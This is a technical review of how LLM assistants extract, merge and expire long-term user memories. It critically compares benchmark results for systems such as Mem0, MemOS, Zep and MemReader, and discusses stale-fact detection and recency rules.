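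A false-memory resistance score means little on its own, because a system that wrote nothing would have perfect resistance and zero recall. Memobase resisted 80.8% of the false memories, and Chen and colleagues attribute scores like this to conservative extraction. But Memobase wrote 17,081 entries, slightly more than Mem0, and scored only 32.3% for accuracy, so it seems to have stored the wrong information rather than less of it.

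F1 partly hides the trade-off because it leaves out entries on subjects that the reference list doesn't cover. MemOS's F1 rose from 79.7% on the medium set to 82.1% on the long one. If F1 used overall accuracy instead of target memory precision, it would have fallen from 66.0% to 57.1%. This stricter score may be more relevant to a product, since the model can read any entry in the store.

#### Long histories

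Mem0's recall dropped from 42.9% to 3.2% when the researchers added irrelevant conversations, although the conversations still contained every fact. Supermemory and MemOS instead found more of the reference memories, but they also wrote many more entries, up from 22,551 to 77,134 for Supermemory, and their accuracy dropped.

Chen and colleagues conclude that memory systems need to get better at handling irrelevant text. That fits Supermemory and MemOS well, but Mem0 may have had a more basic problem. It processed about six times as much text in a quarter of the time and wrote only 2,433 entries. The researchers attribute the shorter time to the smaller number of memories, but Mem0 could also have finished sooner because it skipped or failed on much of its input. If so, we could learn little from the result about how well the model chooses what to keep.

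Mem0 still answered 28.1% of the questions correctly with so few memories, but 828 of the 3,467 questions (24%) ask about details that the user never mentioned. A system with an empty store could get all of these right, because the correct response is to say that the user never mentioned the detail.

#### Updates and types of memory

The benchmark includes 3,122 memories that replace an earlier version. An update counts as correct if the new entry contains all the changed details and the system has replaced the old one or marked it as outdated. On the medium set, Mem0 made 25.5% of updates correctly and missed 74.0%. Even MemOS missed 37.5%. Systems wrote a wrong update at most 1.2% of the time, but Chen and colleagues warn that this doesn't show reliability, because so few updates reached that stage.

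The paper attributes most of the omitted updates to extraction, because a system cannot revise a fact that it never stored. The scores only partly support this. On the medium set, Supermemory's recall was about the same as Mem0's, but it made only 16.4% of updates correctly, compared with 25.5% for Mem0. On the long set, Supermemory's recall rose to 53.0%, but its update accuracy barely improved. Systems evidently also differ in how well they merge a new fact with an old one.

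Several systems had more trouble with facts about other people than with facts about the user. On the medium set, Mem0 correctly stored 33.7% of the memories about the user's traits and tastes but 27.8% of those about relationships. The figures for Supermemory were 32.1% and 20.7%. MemOS, however, did slightly better on relationships than on traits and tastes.

#### How far to trust the scores

The memory company MemTensor helped make HaluMem and also makes MemOS, the system with the highest recall. The researchers knew how their own system worked when they chose what to measure. This does not make the results wrong, and they did publish MemOS's poor resistance to false memories.

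Memories also tend to be easier to extract from simulated users' messages than from real ones. In one published example, a user says in a single sentence that they are a director at Huaxin Consulting and that the job is affecting their mental health. The researchers wrote the list of memories before the conversation, so every fact is there on purpose. Sessions in the medium set contain 10.8 reference memories on average, while many real chats contain none. Evidence from real chats is more limited, though most of the ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues studied were grounded in what the user had written. The scores are also for 2025 versions of these systems.

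A newer benchmark from a different group also shows that extractors miss most of what they should store. In *DyadMem*, Tao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models one session at a time and compared their entries with a reference list. The 16 open-weight models averaged 54% precision and 15% recall, and the four proprietary models averaged 61% and 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 72.5% precision and 24.3% recall. At the end of a series of sessions, a typical model had stored about 75 entries, while the reference list had 324.

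These models aren't necessarily worse than the systems in *HaluMem*, despite their lower recall. The reference lists in *DyadMem* divide conversations into many more entries, including lessons about how the assistant should work with the user, which lowers recall for the same output. An extractor can also miss many entries and still store enough to answer most questions. Kimi K3 had a recall of only 18.6%, but answered 74.9% of the questions correctly from its stored memories. Both benchmarks use generated conversations, so neither establishes how often extractors miss things that real users care about.

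### Extractors that can wait or look things up

The systems so far mostly use *passive extraction*, in which the model reads some text and writes entries in one pass. Kang and colleagues argue for what they call *active extraction*, in which the model first decides whether there is anything to write and whether it knows enough to write it. Their model, MemReader-4B, can add a memory, search the existing ones, hold incomplete information until later, or ignore the message.

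In one test conversation, someone mentions a trip to the Rockies and a friend asks when it was. MemReader-4B waits, because the date will probably be in the next message. In another, Jon announces a plan to open a dance studio. The model searches its memory, finds that Jon was a banker who recently lost his job, and stores the plan. When Audrey promises to "give it a try", a search shows that "it" means a hiking trail already in memory, so the model stores nothing.

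Waiting matters most when an extractor runs after every message, because an extractor that runs at the end of the session already has the date. Searching can still help, because a user may refer to "that project" months after describing it.

Kang and colleagues started from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model. They had a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, work through conversations and choose among the four options, and used 7,000 of these examples to teach the small model the format and the basic behavior. They then trained it further on 3,000 examples with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several attempts and learns from the ones with higher rewards. The reward is a weighted sum:

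reward = valid format + right choice of action + quality of the entry + brevity

To score quality, another language model judges whether an entry is correct, complete and free of invented details. Among the penalties for choosing the wrong action, the largest is for a wrong final decision to add a memory, because it puts a bad entry in the store. The researchers also penalize long reasoning. When the model reasoned at length, it was more likely to consider speculative explanations and then store unsupported details.

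The team also trained a smaller passive extractor, MemReader-0.6B. Both did very well on most of the extraction scores in HaluMem's medium set:

| System | Recall | Accuracy | False-memory resistance | Correct updates | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| MemReader-0.6B, passive | 88.4% | 95.7% | 33.8% | 82.7% | 59.5% |
| MemReader-4B, active | 96.6% | 92.0% | 19.2% | 94.6% | 57.0% |

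The active model had 96.6% recall, but it also stored about four in five of the false memories, or roughly 2,140 of the 2,648. Kang and colleagues mark lower false-memory resistance as better in their table, although higher is better under the definition in *HaluMem*, so the model's worst result appears to be one of its best.

The training data may explain part of this. Kang and colleagues told Gemini 3 Flash to extract anything of long-term value, without distinguishing between the user and the assistant. A model trained on such examples would be unlikely to learn to reject an assistant's guess like "Since you like spicy food". The judge that scored the model's entries checked them against the conversation, which includes the assistant's guess, so it could have accepted an entry based on that guess.

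The better extraction did not lead to better answers. MemReader-4B's answers were correct 57.0% of the time, ten percentage points less than MemOS's, and they contradicted the reference or invented details 28.7% of the time, compared with 15.2% for MemOS. Kang and colleagues suggest that the search method and the answering model may be responsible, but false entries could also be a cause. The comparison is also uneven. The new tests used GPT-4.1 mini to write and judge the answers, while the older systems' scores match those in *HaluMem*, which used GPT-4o for both. Kang and colleagues are also from MemTensor, so the same company was involved in developing the extractor, the benchmark and MemOS.

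It's also unclear how much of the improvement came from active extraction. The passive MemReader-0.6B had 88.4% recall and slightly higher accuracy than the active model, which is several times larger. A fair test would train two models of the same size, one passive and one active. Qiu and colleagues trained the same Qwen3-4B passively on 10,000 examples written by GPT-5.4. Their system then answered 79.9% of the questions in LoCoMo, another benchmark of long conversations, compared with 80.5% when GPT-4.1 mini did the extraction. Training a small model to extract memories seems to help a good deal, whether or not it can wait and search.

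Another approach is to reward an extractor for how useful its entries turn out to be. Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, train one model to play two roles, an extractor that finds facts and a manager that adds, changes or deletes entries. Another model answers questions from the resulting memory, and the reward depends on its answers:

reward = quality of the answers − λ × excess length of the memory

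λ sets how heavily training penalizes a memory store that exceeds a fixed fraction of the conversation. Training is difficult partly because a good answer may depend on something the model stored many sessions earlier. Two attempts can also start the same session with different memories, which makes them hard to compare. The researchers therefore rerun some sessions several times from the same saved memory, so that differences in reward come from what the model did in that session.

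This method doesn't need a reference list of what to extract, and it penalizes a false entry if the entry leads to a wrong answer. But it depends heavily on the training questions. If none of them is about where the user lives, storing the move to Leeds earns no reward and takes up space, so the extractor may learn to leave such asides out.

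## Merging new memories with old ones

An extracted memory is only a candidate until the system compares it with the entries it already has. Suppose the store contains "User works at Acme," from a conversation in February. On May 20 the same user writes, "I've left Acme. I started at Birch on May 3," and the extractor produces "User started at Birch on May 3, 2026." The system has to decide whether the new entry repeats the old one, adds to it or replaces it. The user's message makes clear that they no longer work at Acme, but a model that compares only the two entries has to guess, because people can have two jobs.

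### Mem0's update loop

Later papers often compare their methods with the one that Chhikara, Khant and colleagues (2025), in *Mem0*, published for the memory library of that name. For each candidate, the software uses embedding search to find the ten most similar entries in the store. A language model reads them next to the candidate and chooses an operation:

- **ADD** creates a new entry if no existing one means the same thing.
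- **UPDATE** adds complementary information to an existing entry.
- **DELETE** removes an entry that the candidate contradicts.
- **NOOP**, short for "no operation", leaves the store as it is.

If the store contains "User's sister is vegetarian" and the user says that she has started eating fish, the model should update the entry. When an entry about a new job at Birch arrives, the model should keep it and remove the entry about the old job at Acme.

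The loop depends heavily on the search. If "User works at Acme" is not among the ten results, the model does not detect the conflict and adds the second job beside the first. The model can also delete an entry that is still true, so the fact is lost from the store. In HaluMem, the 2025 version of Mem0 made only about a quarter of the updates it should have.

Mem0 has since abandoned the loop. Version 2.0.0, released on April 14, 2026, stopped updating and deleting memories during extraction, according to the release notes in Mem0's *SDK & Tools*. One model call now extracts the facts, and the software only adds them. The software still looks up similar entries, but uses them to avoid duplicates and link related memories, according to *Mem0*, a May 2026 review of the code. The description of version 2.2.1, from September 2026, still includes the phrase "nothing is overwritten" (Mem0).

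Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that the company made the change because overwriting sometimes erased key details of the original fact, and deletion sometimes removed information that mattered later. If a user moves from New York to San Francisco, an assistant that keeps both cities can still understand a reference to the user's old neighborhood. Dropping the comparison step also roughly halved extraction time.

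With the new version, Mem0's overall score on LongMemEval rose from 67.8 to 94.4. Its score rose from 79.5 to 93.6 on questions about facts that had changed, and from 51.1 to 97.0 on questions about time. However, the company also added keyword and name matching to its search and began storing what the assistant had said, so these results don't isolate the effect of no longer overwriting memories.

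Keeping everything also means that the search or the answering model must later work out which of two conflicting entries is current. On BEAM, a benchmark with much longer histories, the new version scored 88.3 on following preferences but only 35.7 on resolving contradictions, its lowest result in the one-million-token test. Mem0 published no BEAM scores for the old version, so the loop may have done no better. However, *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study in which stores that only added entries did worse than no memory once earlier facts reversed, while revoking the contradicted entries kept accuracy up.

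Mem0 now lets developers limit a search to the latest version of a memory (Mem0). They can also delete an entry together with the older ones it replaced. Without this option, deleting "User works at Birch" could cause the assistant to go back to using an older entry, "User works at Acme."

### Overwriting, dating or rebuilding

Overwriting an old memory keeps the store small and leaves one answer to each question, but how much history survives depends on how the new memory is worded. *Thinking Ahead* (Chopra, Chintalapudi and colleagues, 2026) instructs its model to rewrite a contradicted fact under the same identifier and to describe the change if the fact has evolved. The model might write "User has worked at Birch since May 3, 2026, and previously worked at Acme." Without that instruction, a model could write "User works at Birch" and lose both the old employer and the start date.

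A second design keeps both versions and dates them. Cloudflare's memory service for developers keeps the old version of a fact but returns the latest one in searches, according to the company's *How Agent Memory works*. The graph version of Mem0 that Chhikara and colleagues tested similarly marked an outdated relationship as invalid instead of deleting it. Zep also stores facts in a graph, as connections between people, companies and other entities. Zep's *Mem0 Migration* describes this as a "temporal knowledge graph" that tracks facts as they evolve.

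Zep's graph separates when a fact held in the world from when the system recorded it. *Ingest*, a set of notes on memory software, uses the term "bi-temporal" for this. If the user first mentioned Acme on February 10, the two jobs would look like this after the May conversation:

| Fact | Held from | Held until | Recorded | Marked as ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User works at Acme | Unknown | May 3, 2026 | February 10, 2026 | May 20, 2026 |
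| User works at Birch | May 3, 2026 | Still holds | May 20, 2026 | Not ended |

The end date for Acme is an inference, because the user may have left in April and taken a few weeks off. The second pair of dates helps a developer find the cause of a mistake. Suppose the assistant drafted a letter on May 12 that named Acme as the employer. The letter was wrong, but the table shows that the user had not yet mentioned the new job, so the developer can rule out a failed search or a bad merge.

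The third design throws away the old profile and writes a new one from the transcripts. Anthropic's older daily summary worked roughly like this. The model sees "I've left Acme" in the user's own words, and an error in last week's profile doesn't carry over unless the model makes it again. The disadvantage is the cost. Suppose a user has 100 conversations of 10,000 tokens each. Reading each one once takes a million tokens. Rebuilding the profile after every conversation takes

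10,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 50.5 million tokens

Rebuilding after every tenth conversation reduces this to 5.5 million. Two rebuilds can also emphasize different things, so a detail could disappear from the profile one week and return the next.

The three designs leave the assistant able to answer different questions about the user's work:

| Later question | Overwriting | Keeping dated versions | Rebuilding from transcripts |
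|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the user work now? | Birch | Birch | Birch, if the model follows the later message |
| When did the user start there? | May 3, if the rewrite kept the date | May 3 | May 3, from the profile or the transcript |
| Where did the user work before? | Acme, only if the new wording mentions it | Acme | Acme, from the profile or the transcript |
| Which employer did the system have on file on May 12? | No answer | Acme | Acme, only if the system kept the old profile |
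| Why did the user leave Acme? | No answer | No answer, unless the extractor stored a reason | Whatever the user said about it |

The advantage in the last row comes from keeping the transcripts, which any of the designs could do. Rusu and colleagues compared searching the original messages with searching their extracted graph on 78 LongMemEval questions about facts that had changed. Searching the messages led to correct answers on 59.0% of the questions and searching the graph on 51.3%, a difference of only six questions. Their graph had no step for resolving conflicts, so the result is little evidence about Zep's graph.

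A system can also combine designs. Since version 2.2.0, Mem0 can have a model fill in a profile from a user's stored memories. The profile is a short, current summary, and the software never overwrites the memories themselves. Building the profile from memories takes much less compute than rereading the transcripts, but the profile can't include anything the extractor missed.

### What repeated rewriting loses

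Even a store without contradictions needs some merging, because users repeat themselves. Rusu and colleagues treat two items as the same if they have the same type and title, or if their embeddings have a similarity above 0.92. Checking a threshold like this takes little compute, but "User works at Acme" and "User works at Birch" differ by one word and may also score as very similar.

Chopra and colleagues use a model to merge memories after every 50 new facts. The software groups similar facts, and the model combines those in each group whose latest dates fall within seven days of each other. This time limit should stop the model from merging a job from February with one from May. The model is prompted to write a single coherent sentence that captures "all the details", which gets harder as the group grows.

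Merging also conflicts with the rule that each entry should contain one fact. One entry in *Thinking Ahead* records a user's rules for buying games and adds that the user is muting sale notifications until after a trip in March. After the trip, the note about notifications is out of date but the rules still apply, so the system has to rewrite the entry again.

Each rewrite starts from the result of the previous one, so a detail that the model drops can't come back unless the system returns to the transcript. If every rewrite keeps a given detail with probability $p$, and the rewrites are independent, the chance that it survives $n$ of them is

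$p^n$

If a model has a 98% chance of keeping a detail each time it rewrites a memory, the detail has only a 36% chance of surviving 50 rewrites. In practice, the chance varies by detail. The model will probably keep the user's name every time, but it is more likely to drop a qualification like "only on weekdays".

A model that rewrites its accumulated notes as a whole can lose nearly all of them in one step. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *context collapse* and gives an example from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps. At step 60 the model's notes had 18,282 tokens and its accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model shortened them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it reached without such notes. This is one case, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens. To prevent it, the researchers kept the notes as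 separate items and changed a few at a time.

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) found that memories can degrade gradually as a model keeps rewriting them. GPT-5.4 could solve 19 visual puzzles every time without memory, but its accuracy fell as it repeatedly consolidated lessons from earlier attempts. It received correct solutions at every consolidation step, so bad source material can't explain the decline. The rewrites dropped useful details and introduced rules that the solutions didn't support.

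*Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed memories from conversations through repeated extraction and consolidation. Over successive rounds, the entries increasingly misstated when an event took place and whether it was planned, uncertain or real. In one case, a woman's plan for an academy turned into the statement that she "is actively building" it. Replacing a correct entry with a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, depending on the model. Removing the correct entry raised it by 93 to 99.5 points on questions that needed the entry. The tests used entries that mattered to the answer, so most distortions in a real store would do less harm. But the results suggest that when an entry does matter, distorting it can be almost as bad as removing it.

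*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) illustrates how a mild preference could become stronger with each summary until the assistant acts against what the user wanted. For example, "User would rather avoid early flights" might become "User avoids early flights" and then "User refuses early flights". Each change is small enough that a check against only the previous version could miss it.

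### Keeping several possibilities

All of these designs eventually keep only one statement, even when the evidence is ambiguous. A user who asks for three vegetarian recipes may be vegetarian, or may be cooking for someone who is. In *Belief Memory*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) store both possibilities as separate candidates, each with a confidence score. They are concerned about self-reinforcing errors. For example, if an agent records that a service "failed" after a few timeouts, it stops using the service and never finds out that the problem was temporary.

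A new candidate starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. When another message supports it with strength $\Delta$, the score $p$ becomes

$p_{new} = \min(1 - (1 - p)(1 - \Delta),\ 0.99)$

An entry for a job at Acme that starts with a score of 0.8 and gets further support of 0.6 rises to 0.92. When the user mentions a job at Birch, the system adds it with its own score, cuts Acme's score to 0.25 and archives the earlier value. A later search returns both jobs with their scores, and the answering model can weigh them.

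The scores don't have to add up to one, and Liao and colleagues say they are not calibrated probabilities. The model that extracts the fact also estimates the strength of the evidence. Since no candidate starts below 0.7, even a weak guess looks fairly certain. The formula also treats each supporting message as separate evidence, so the score would rise if a user repeated an offhand remark or the extractor misread it twice.

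On LoCoMo, the system scored 42.38 with GPT-4o mini on word-level F1, which measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference. Mem0 scored 35.20 when the researchers ran it, but its official score was 40.99, so the system's advantage may be quite small. Replacing the weighted candidates with single conclusions lowered the system's score to 22.58. Mem0 also stores single conclusions but scored much higher, so the reduced version was probably a poor substitute for an ordinary memory system.

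A test of correcting mistakes provides better evidence. An agent doing simulated household tasks had false conclusions placed in its memory, then received a mix of valid and noisy observations. The system corrected nearly twice as many false conclusions as a store that kept single answers.

### Training a model to manage the store

In the systems so far, a prompt tells the model when to merge or delete. *Memory-R1*, from 2025, instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to choose the operations, with rewards based on the final answers. *Memory-R2* trains the extractor as well. Yan and colleagues compare them with Mem0 on LoCoMo, using the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, throughout:

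| System | Word-level F1 | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, not trained for the task | 30.61 | 53.30% |
| Memory-R1 | 43.14 | 61.51% |
| Memory-R2 | 50.60 | 80.99% |

Both trained systems learned from other LoCoMo conversations, which gives them an advantage over Mem0. But Memory-R2 needed only two training conversations, and it also outperformed its untrained version on other benchmarks. Part of its gain comes from a trained answering model. With a fixed answering model, training the memory system raised F1 from 30.6 to 49.7, so most of the improvement seems to come from better memories.

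In another comparison, training only the manager gave an F1 of 45.34, and 16.1% of the evidence needed for the questions was missing from memory. Training only the extractor gave an F1 of 28.30, and 56.5% of the evidence was missing. Yan and colleagues conclude that extraction is more fragile when left untrained, but these figures suggest that the manager is. An untrained manager can apparently discard or overwrite much of what a good extractor finds.

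Long histories are hard to train on, so Yan and colleagues started with 8 sessions, then moved to 16 and 32. When they trained on 32 sessions from the start, validation F1 peaked at 0.47 and then fell to 0.27, and the share of missing evidence rose from under 10% to over 70%.

As with extraction, what a manager learns to keep depends on the training questions. It would also get the same reward for a correct entry whether or not anyone could trace its source.

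### Making a bad merge reversible

Every kind of manager makes mistakes, so a developer needs a way to undo them. Keeping the transcripts matters most, because the system can recover lost details only from them. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* proposes periodically checking the live store against an unchangeable record. Comparing each entry with the original message, as well as last week's wording, would show that "refuses early flights" began as a mild preference.

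The system can do this only if merging preserves *provenance*, the record of which message each entry came from. Chopra and colleagues have the model list the identifiers of all the facts it combined and of the conversations behind them. Having ordinary software copy these identifiers would be safer, since a model could leave one out. The record should also include who said what. Otherwise, a merge could combine the user's statement with the assistant's guess, and nobody could separate them again.

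Developers can also have the manager write to a new version of the store while conversations keep using the old one, as Anthropic's dreaming process for agents does. The software can test the new version before switching to it. Even a simple limit on how much a store may shrink would have stopped the drop from 18,282 tokens to 122. Checking a sample of entries against their sources could catch less obvious errors, such as a plan rewritten as a fact.

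If a problem appears only after the switch, the developer can return to the earlier version, but that version lacks everything the system has learned since. Going back to a store from May 19 would bring back the memory that the user works at Acme, so the system has to extract memories from the later conversations again before anyone relies on the restored store.

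## Detecting memories that have gone out of date

A *stale memory* was true when the extractor wrote it but no longer is. Merging works only when a new entry arrives and the system recognizes that it concerns the same thing as an old one, and a memory can go out of date without either happening. Comparing a stale memory with its source message, a check that exposes many other errors, doesn't help because the message still supports it.

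A memory can go out of date just because a date passes. OpenAI gives the example "The user is planning their birthday party for next Saturday", which is wrong once that Saturday has passed, even if the user never opens the app again. In another of its examples, a stale memory leads ChatGPT to recommend all-night restaurants in Singapore to a user who is back in California.

If the extractor stored an actual date, ordinary software can find plans whose dates have passed by comparing them with the calendar. This comparison doesn't show whether the event took place. If a user planned a trip to Singapore but canceled it, rewriting the plan as "You went to Singapore in July 2026" replaces an outdated memory with a false one. "User planned to visit Singapore in July 2026" would be true whether or not the user went.

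A user may also state a change directly, as in "I've left Acme." The message shows that the old entry is out of date, so the system mainly has to find that entry. But many changes are only implied by what the user says about something else, and these are the hardest to detect.

### Changes that the user only implies

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of implied change. In the first, an attribute changes without the user saying so directly, as when a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. In the second, a change in one attribute makes another out of date. For example, a user asks for gear for a daily bike commute, and months later says, "I broke my leg while playing basketball yesterday." The second message doesn't mention cycling, so a search for memories similar to it may not find the commute, but the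 assistant should no longer suggest riding to work that week.

The benchmark has 400 scenarios, divided equally between the two kinds. A language model wrote an early remark and a later one that undermined it, another model rejected pairs in which the conflict was too obvious, and human experts reviewed and edited the results. The researchers then placed both remarks in a history of up to 150,000 tokens, among unrelated conversations. They asked about each scenario in three ways, for a total of 1,200 questions:

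- A direct question asks whether the old fact still holds, such as "does the user still commute by cycling?"
- A question with a false assumption asks for a bike maintenance plan because the user rides every day.
- An ordinary request mentions neither remark, such as "Can you suggest a commute plan for this week?"

In the table, each cell gives the score for changes to the same attribute first, then for changes that undo another attribute.

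| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% / 69.0% | 30.0% / 14.0% | 71.0% / 55.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.0% / 42.0% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 39.0% / 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% / 9.0% | 2.0% / 2.0% | 29.0% / 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30.0% / 9.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 11.0% / 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 52.5% / 21.5% | 1.0% / 0.5% | 23.5% / 7.5% | 17.8% |
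| Mem0 | 17.0% / 3.5% | 1.0% / 0.0% | 22.0% / 6.5% | 8.3% |
| Zep | 10.0% / 3.0% | 0.0% / 1.0% | 19.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% |
| CUPMem | 91.0% / 89.0% | 78.0% / 75.0% | 32.0% / 43.0% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best plain model. When asked directly, it usually answered that the old fact no longer held, but it accepted the false assumption in most questions that treated the fact as current. This matters because people's requests often contain assumptions, including outdated ones they haven't thought about.

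The memory systems all ran on GPT-4o mini, so their scores are weak evidence of how they compare with Gemini. Only LightMem and the researchers' own prototype, CUPMem, did better than plain GPT-4o mini. This comparison somewhat favors the plain model. The researchers shortened the histories to fit its context window by removing only unrelated conversations, so its input always included both remarks.

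CUPMem does most of its processing when a new conversation arrives. It extracts possible changes and looks for older memories they could affect, including those in related areas. For example, if the user moves, it checks memories about their commute. A model then keeps each old memory, marks it as stale, replaces it, or marks the current value as unknown. The answering model may rely only on memories that pass this check, and the software blocks assumptions that contradict them. This explains the large gain on questions with false assumptions. CUPMem did much worse on ordinary requests, possibly because they contain no assumption to block.

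Every scenario in the benchmark contains a real change, so the benchmark can't detect whether a system discards too many memories. A system that declared all old memories outdated would get every direct question right. Some of the inferences are also debatable. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland finds a bark scorpion in their boot during relentless dry heat. The expected conclusion is that they no longer live in Portland, but they could have been on vacation.

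### Why finding the new fact is not enough

LightMem often found the new evidence and still gave the wrong answer. When Chao and colleagues made ordinary requests, the new evidence was among its top 20 search results 67.8% of the time, yet 78.6% of those answers failed. When the requests contained false assumptions, LightMem found the evidence more often, but 99.0% of the answers failed.

One reason is that a question about commuting resembles the old entry about cycling more than the new one about a broken leg. LightMem's search ranked the old evidence first for 88.2% of direct questions and the new evidence first for only 5.2%. The system could have resolved the conflict earlier, when it stored the new evidence. It retrieved the old evidence at that point in 60.5% of cases, but classified only 3.3% of those old entries as needing an update. The answering model therefore received both entries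 with no indication that the new one undermined the old one.

An outdated fact can mislead a model even when the conflict is obvious and the rule for resolving it is in the prompt. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replace lower-numbered ones. When one statement gave the current fact and the other three were unrelated, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B both answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In all 50 new errors, the models gave the old value.

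These results probably overstate the problem for personal memories. The benchmark's updates are invented, and many of the old values match what models learned in training. One update, for example, changes the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd. A model has no such prior knowledge of where a user lives. Both models are also small, and the larger one did much better.

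### Expiry dates and recency rules

Developers can try to remove stale memories in several ways, each of which can also remove true ones:

| Remedy | Changes it can catch | A true fact it could discard |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | A date passes | "User's sister is vegetarian", after 90 days without a mention |
| Newest entry wins | The user states a new value | "User drinks coffee in the morning", after "User drinks tea in the evening" |
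| Check at write time | Stated and implied changes | "User cycles to work", deleted because of a leg that heals in three months |
| Check at read time | Stated and implied changes, and changes in outside systems | "User lives in Seattle", ignored because of a two-week stay in Austin |
| Asking the user | Anything the user can confirm | None, if the user answers carefully |

An expiry date needs no model and no new evidence, but the right length depends on how long a fact usually lasts. If a type of fact lasts $T$ on average and is equally likely to change at any time, then the share of entries that are still true when they expire after time $d$ is

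$e^{-d/T}$

If users move once every five years on average, about 95% of the home addresses that a 90-day limit deletes will still be correct. A hotel saved for a one-week trip will almost always be out of date when the same limit deletes it, but it will have stayed in use for nearly three months after the trip ended. Expiry therefore works best when the extractor can take the end date from the conversation.

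Ren and Zhang (2026), in *When Nothing Announces the Change*, tested whether discarding memories after a fixed number of runs helps an agent cope with changes outside the conversation. In their opening example, an agent looks up a friend's phone number, finds the matching payment account and stores it. Someone else later gets the number, and the agent's next payment goes to a stranger. They ran 49 tasks ten times each in simulated apps, changing the underlying data at irregular points. After a relevant change, an agent that kept relying on its memories succeeded 12.0% of the time. Discarding memories after two, three or four runs raised this to between 65.8% and 70.1%. With the shortest limit, the agent averaged about seven model calls per run during periods when only irrelevant data had changed, mostly to work out again what it had already learned. A method that checked the live data needed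 about one call per run.

A recency rule instead keeps every entry until a newer one about the same thing replaces it. This works well when changes are clearly stated. In a test in *TEPA* (2026), keeping the latest value gave 89.0% accuracy, the same as the paper's more elaborate method, while a store that added entries without replacing old ones scored 58.3%.

Applying the rule in a separate step from the search for evidence seems to matter more than having ordinary software apply it. *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory* (2026) first has a model list the candidate facts with their version numbers, then chooses the newest in a separate step. This raised accuracy on questions about a single fact by an average of 10.8 points. Using code for the final choice accounted for only about 2 points of that gain, and for none of it with the longest histories. The method did not improve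 accuracy on LongMemEval, where facts come from conversations without version numbers.

#### What the repair costs

A recency rule can't choose the newer entry unless the system recognizes that two entries are about the same fact. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested what happens when a system doesn't recognize this, using 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as the team a cyclist rode for. Embedding search returned an outdated version first for 53.0% of the test questions, because the old and new statements name the same person and match the question about equally well.

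The table shows several repairs. Each pair of scores gives the correct answers from Qwen2.5-14B first, then from GLM-4.6.

| Method | Current fact ranked first | Correct answers without dates | Correct answers with dates shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding search | 46.4% | 55.8% / 61.1% | 95.9% / 95.7% |
| Search, then put the newer of the top two first | 92.5% | 32.9% / 67.7% | 95.7% / 94.4% |
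| Overwrite entries with similar embeddings | 85.9% | 87.4% / 87.2% | 92.9% / 91.5% |
| Overwrite entries that contain the same full name | 97.2% | 97.9% / 97.4% | 97.9% / 97.0% |

Putting the newer statement first doubled the retrieval score but made Qwen's answers much worse, because the old statement was still in the context and nothing marked it as old. Showing the year beside each statement fixed most of the problem and added almost no overhead. If the stored dates are reliable, showing them is worth trying before building anything more complicated.

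Overwriting works without dates, but it depends heavily on recognizing when different names refer to the same person or thing. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", matching full names put the current fact first only 16.9% of the time, and matching by embeddings did so 51.3% of the time. A program that linked short names to full ones, in both the stored statements and the question, reached 83.1%. The benchmark does not cover pronouns or phrases like "my sister", which are common in chats and probably harder to link.

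Murshed also tested existing software on 150 of the facts. Graphiti, the graph software behind Zep's dated facts, correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search ignored those marks. When the search took the marks into account, Qwen's correct answers rose from 59.3% to 89.3%. Qwen answered 72.0% of questions correctly with an old release of Mem0 that updated entries, and 62.7% with version 2.0.11, which only adds them.

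#### When the newest entry should not win

A recency rule discards a true fact when two values hold at once. *MemConflict* (2026) separates such conditional preferences from real updates and requires the system to recover the condition under which each value applies. In a version of Murshed's test that allowed a fact to have several current values, a store that kept one value per fact preserved 89.0% of the current values, compared with 94.0% for a store that kept everything and favored recent entries.

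The newer statement can also be wrong. For stores that several agents share, *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes software that leaves some conflicts open instead of always accepting the latest entry. This reduced incorrect overwrites by 67.8% on one benchmark and 45.3% on another, but it also settled fewer cases. *MoM* (2026) tested 140 cases in which two reports gave different locations for an object and only a later check showed which was right. Keeping both locations until the check led to 97.9% correct answers afterward, compared with 39.3% for Graphiti, which usually chose one location as soon as the second report arrived.

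### Checking when a memory is written

When a change is only implied, a model has to judge which old memories a new one affects. If it does this when it saves the new memory, later conversations can start with a corrected store, but a wrong judgment affects all of those conversations.

One method that Murshed tested, ERASE, retrieves the five stored facts closest to each new statement and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6 making these decisions, Qwen answered 98.0% of the questions correctly. When Qwen2.5-14B made the decisions, it deleted facts about people and organizations that the new statement had not mentioned. The search then found no version, old or new, of 13.3% of the facts.

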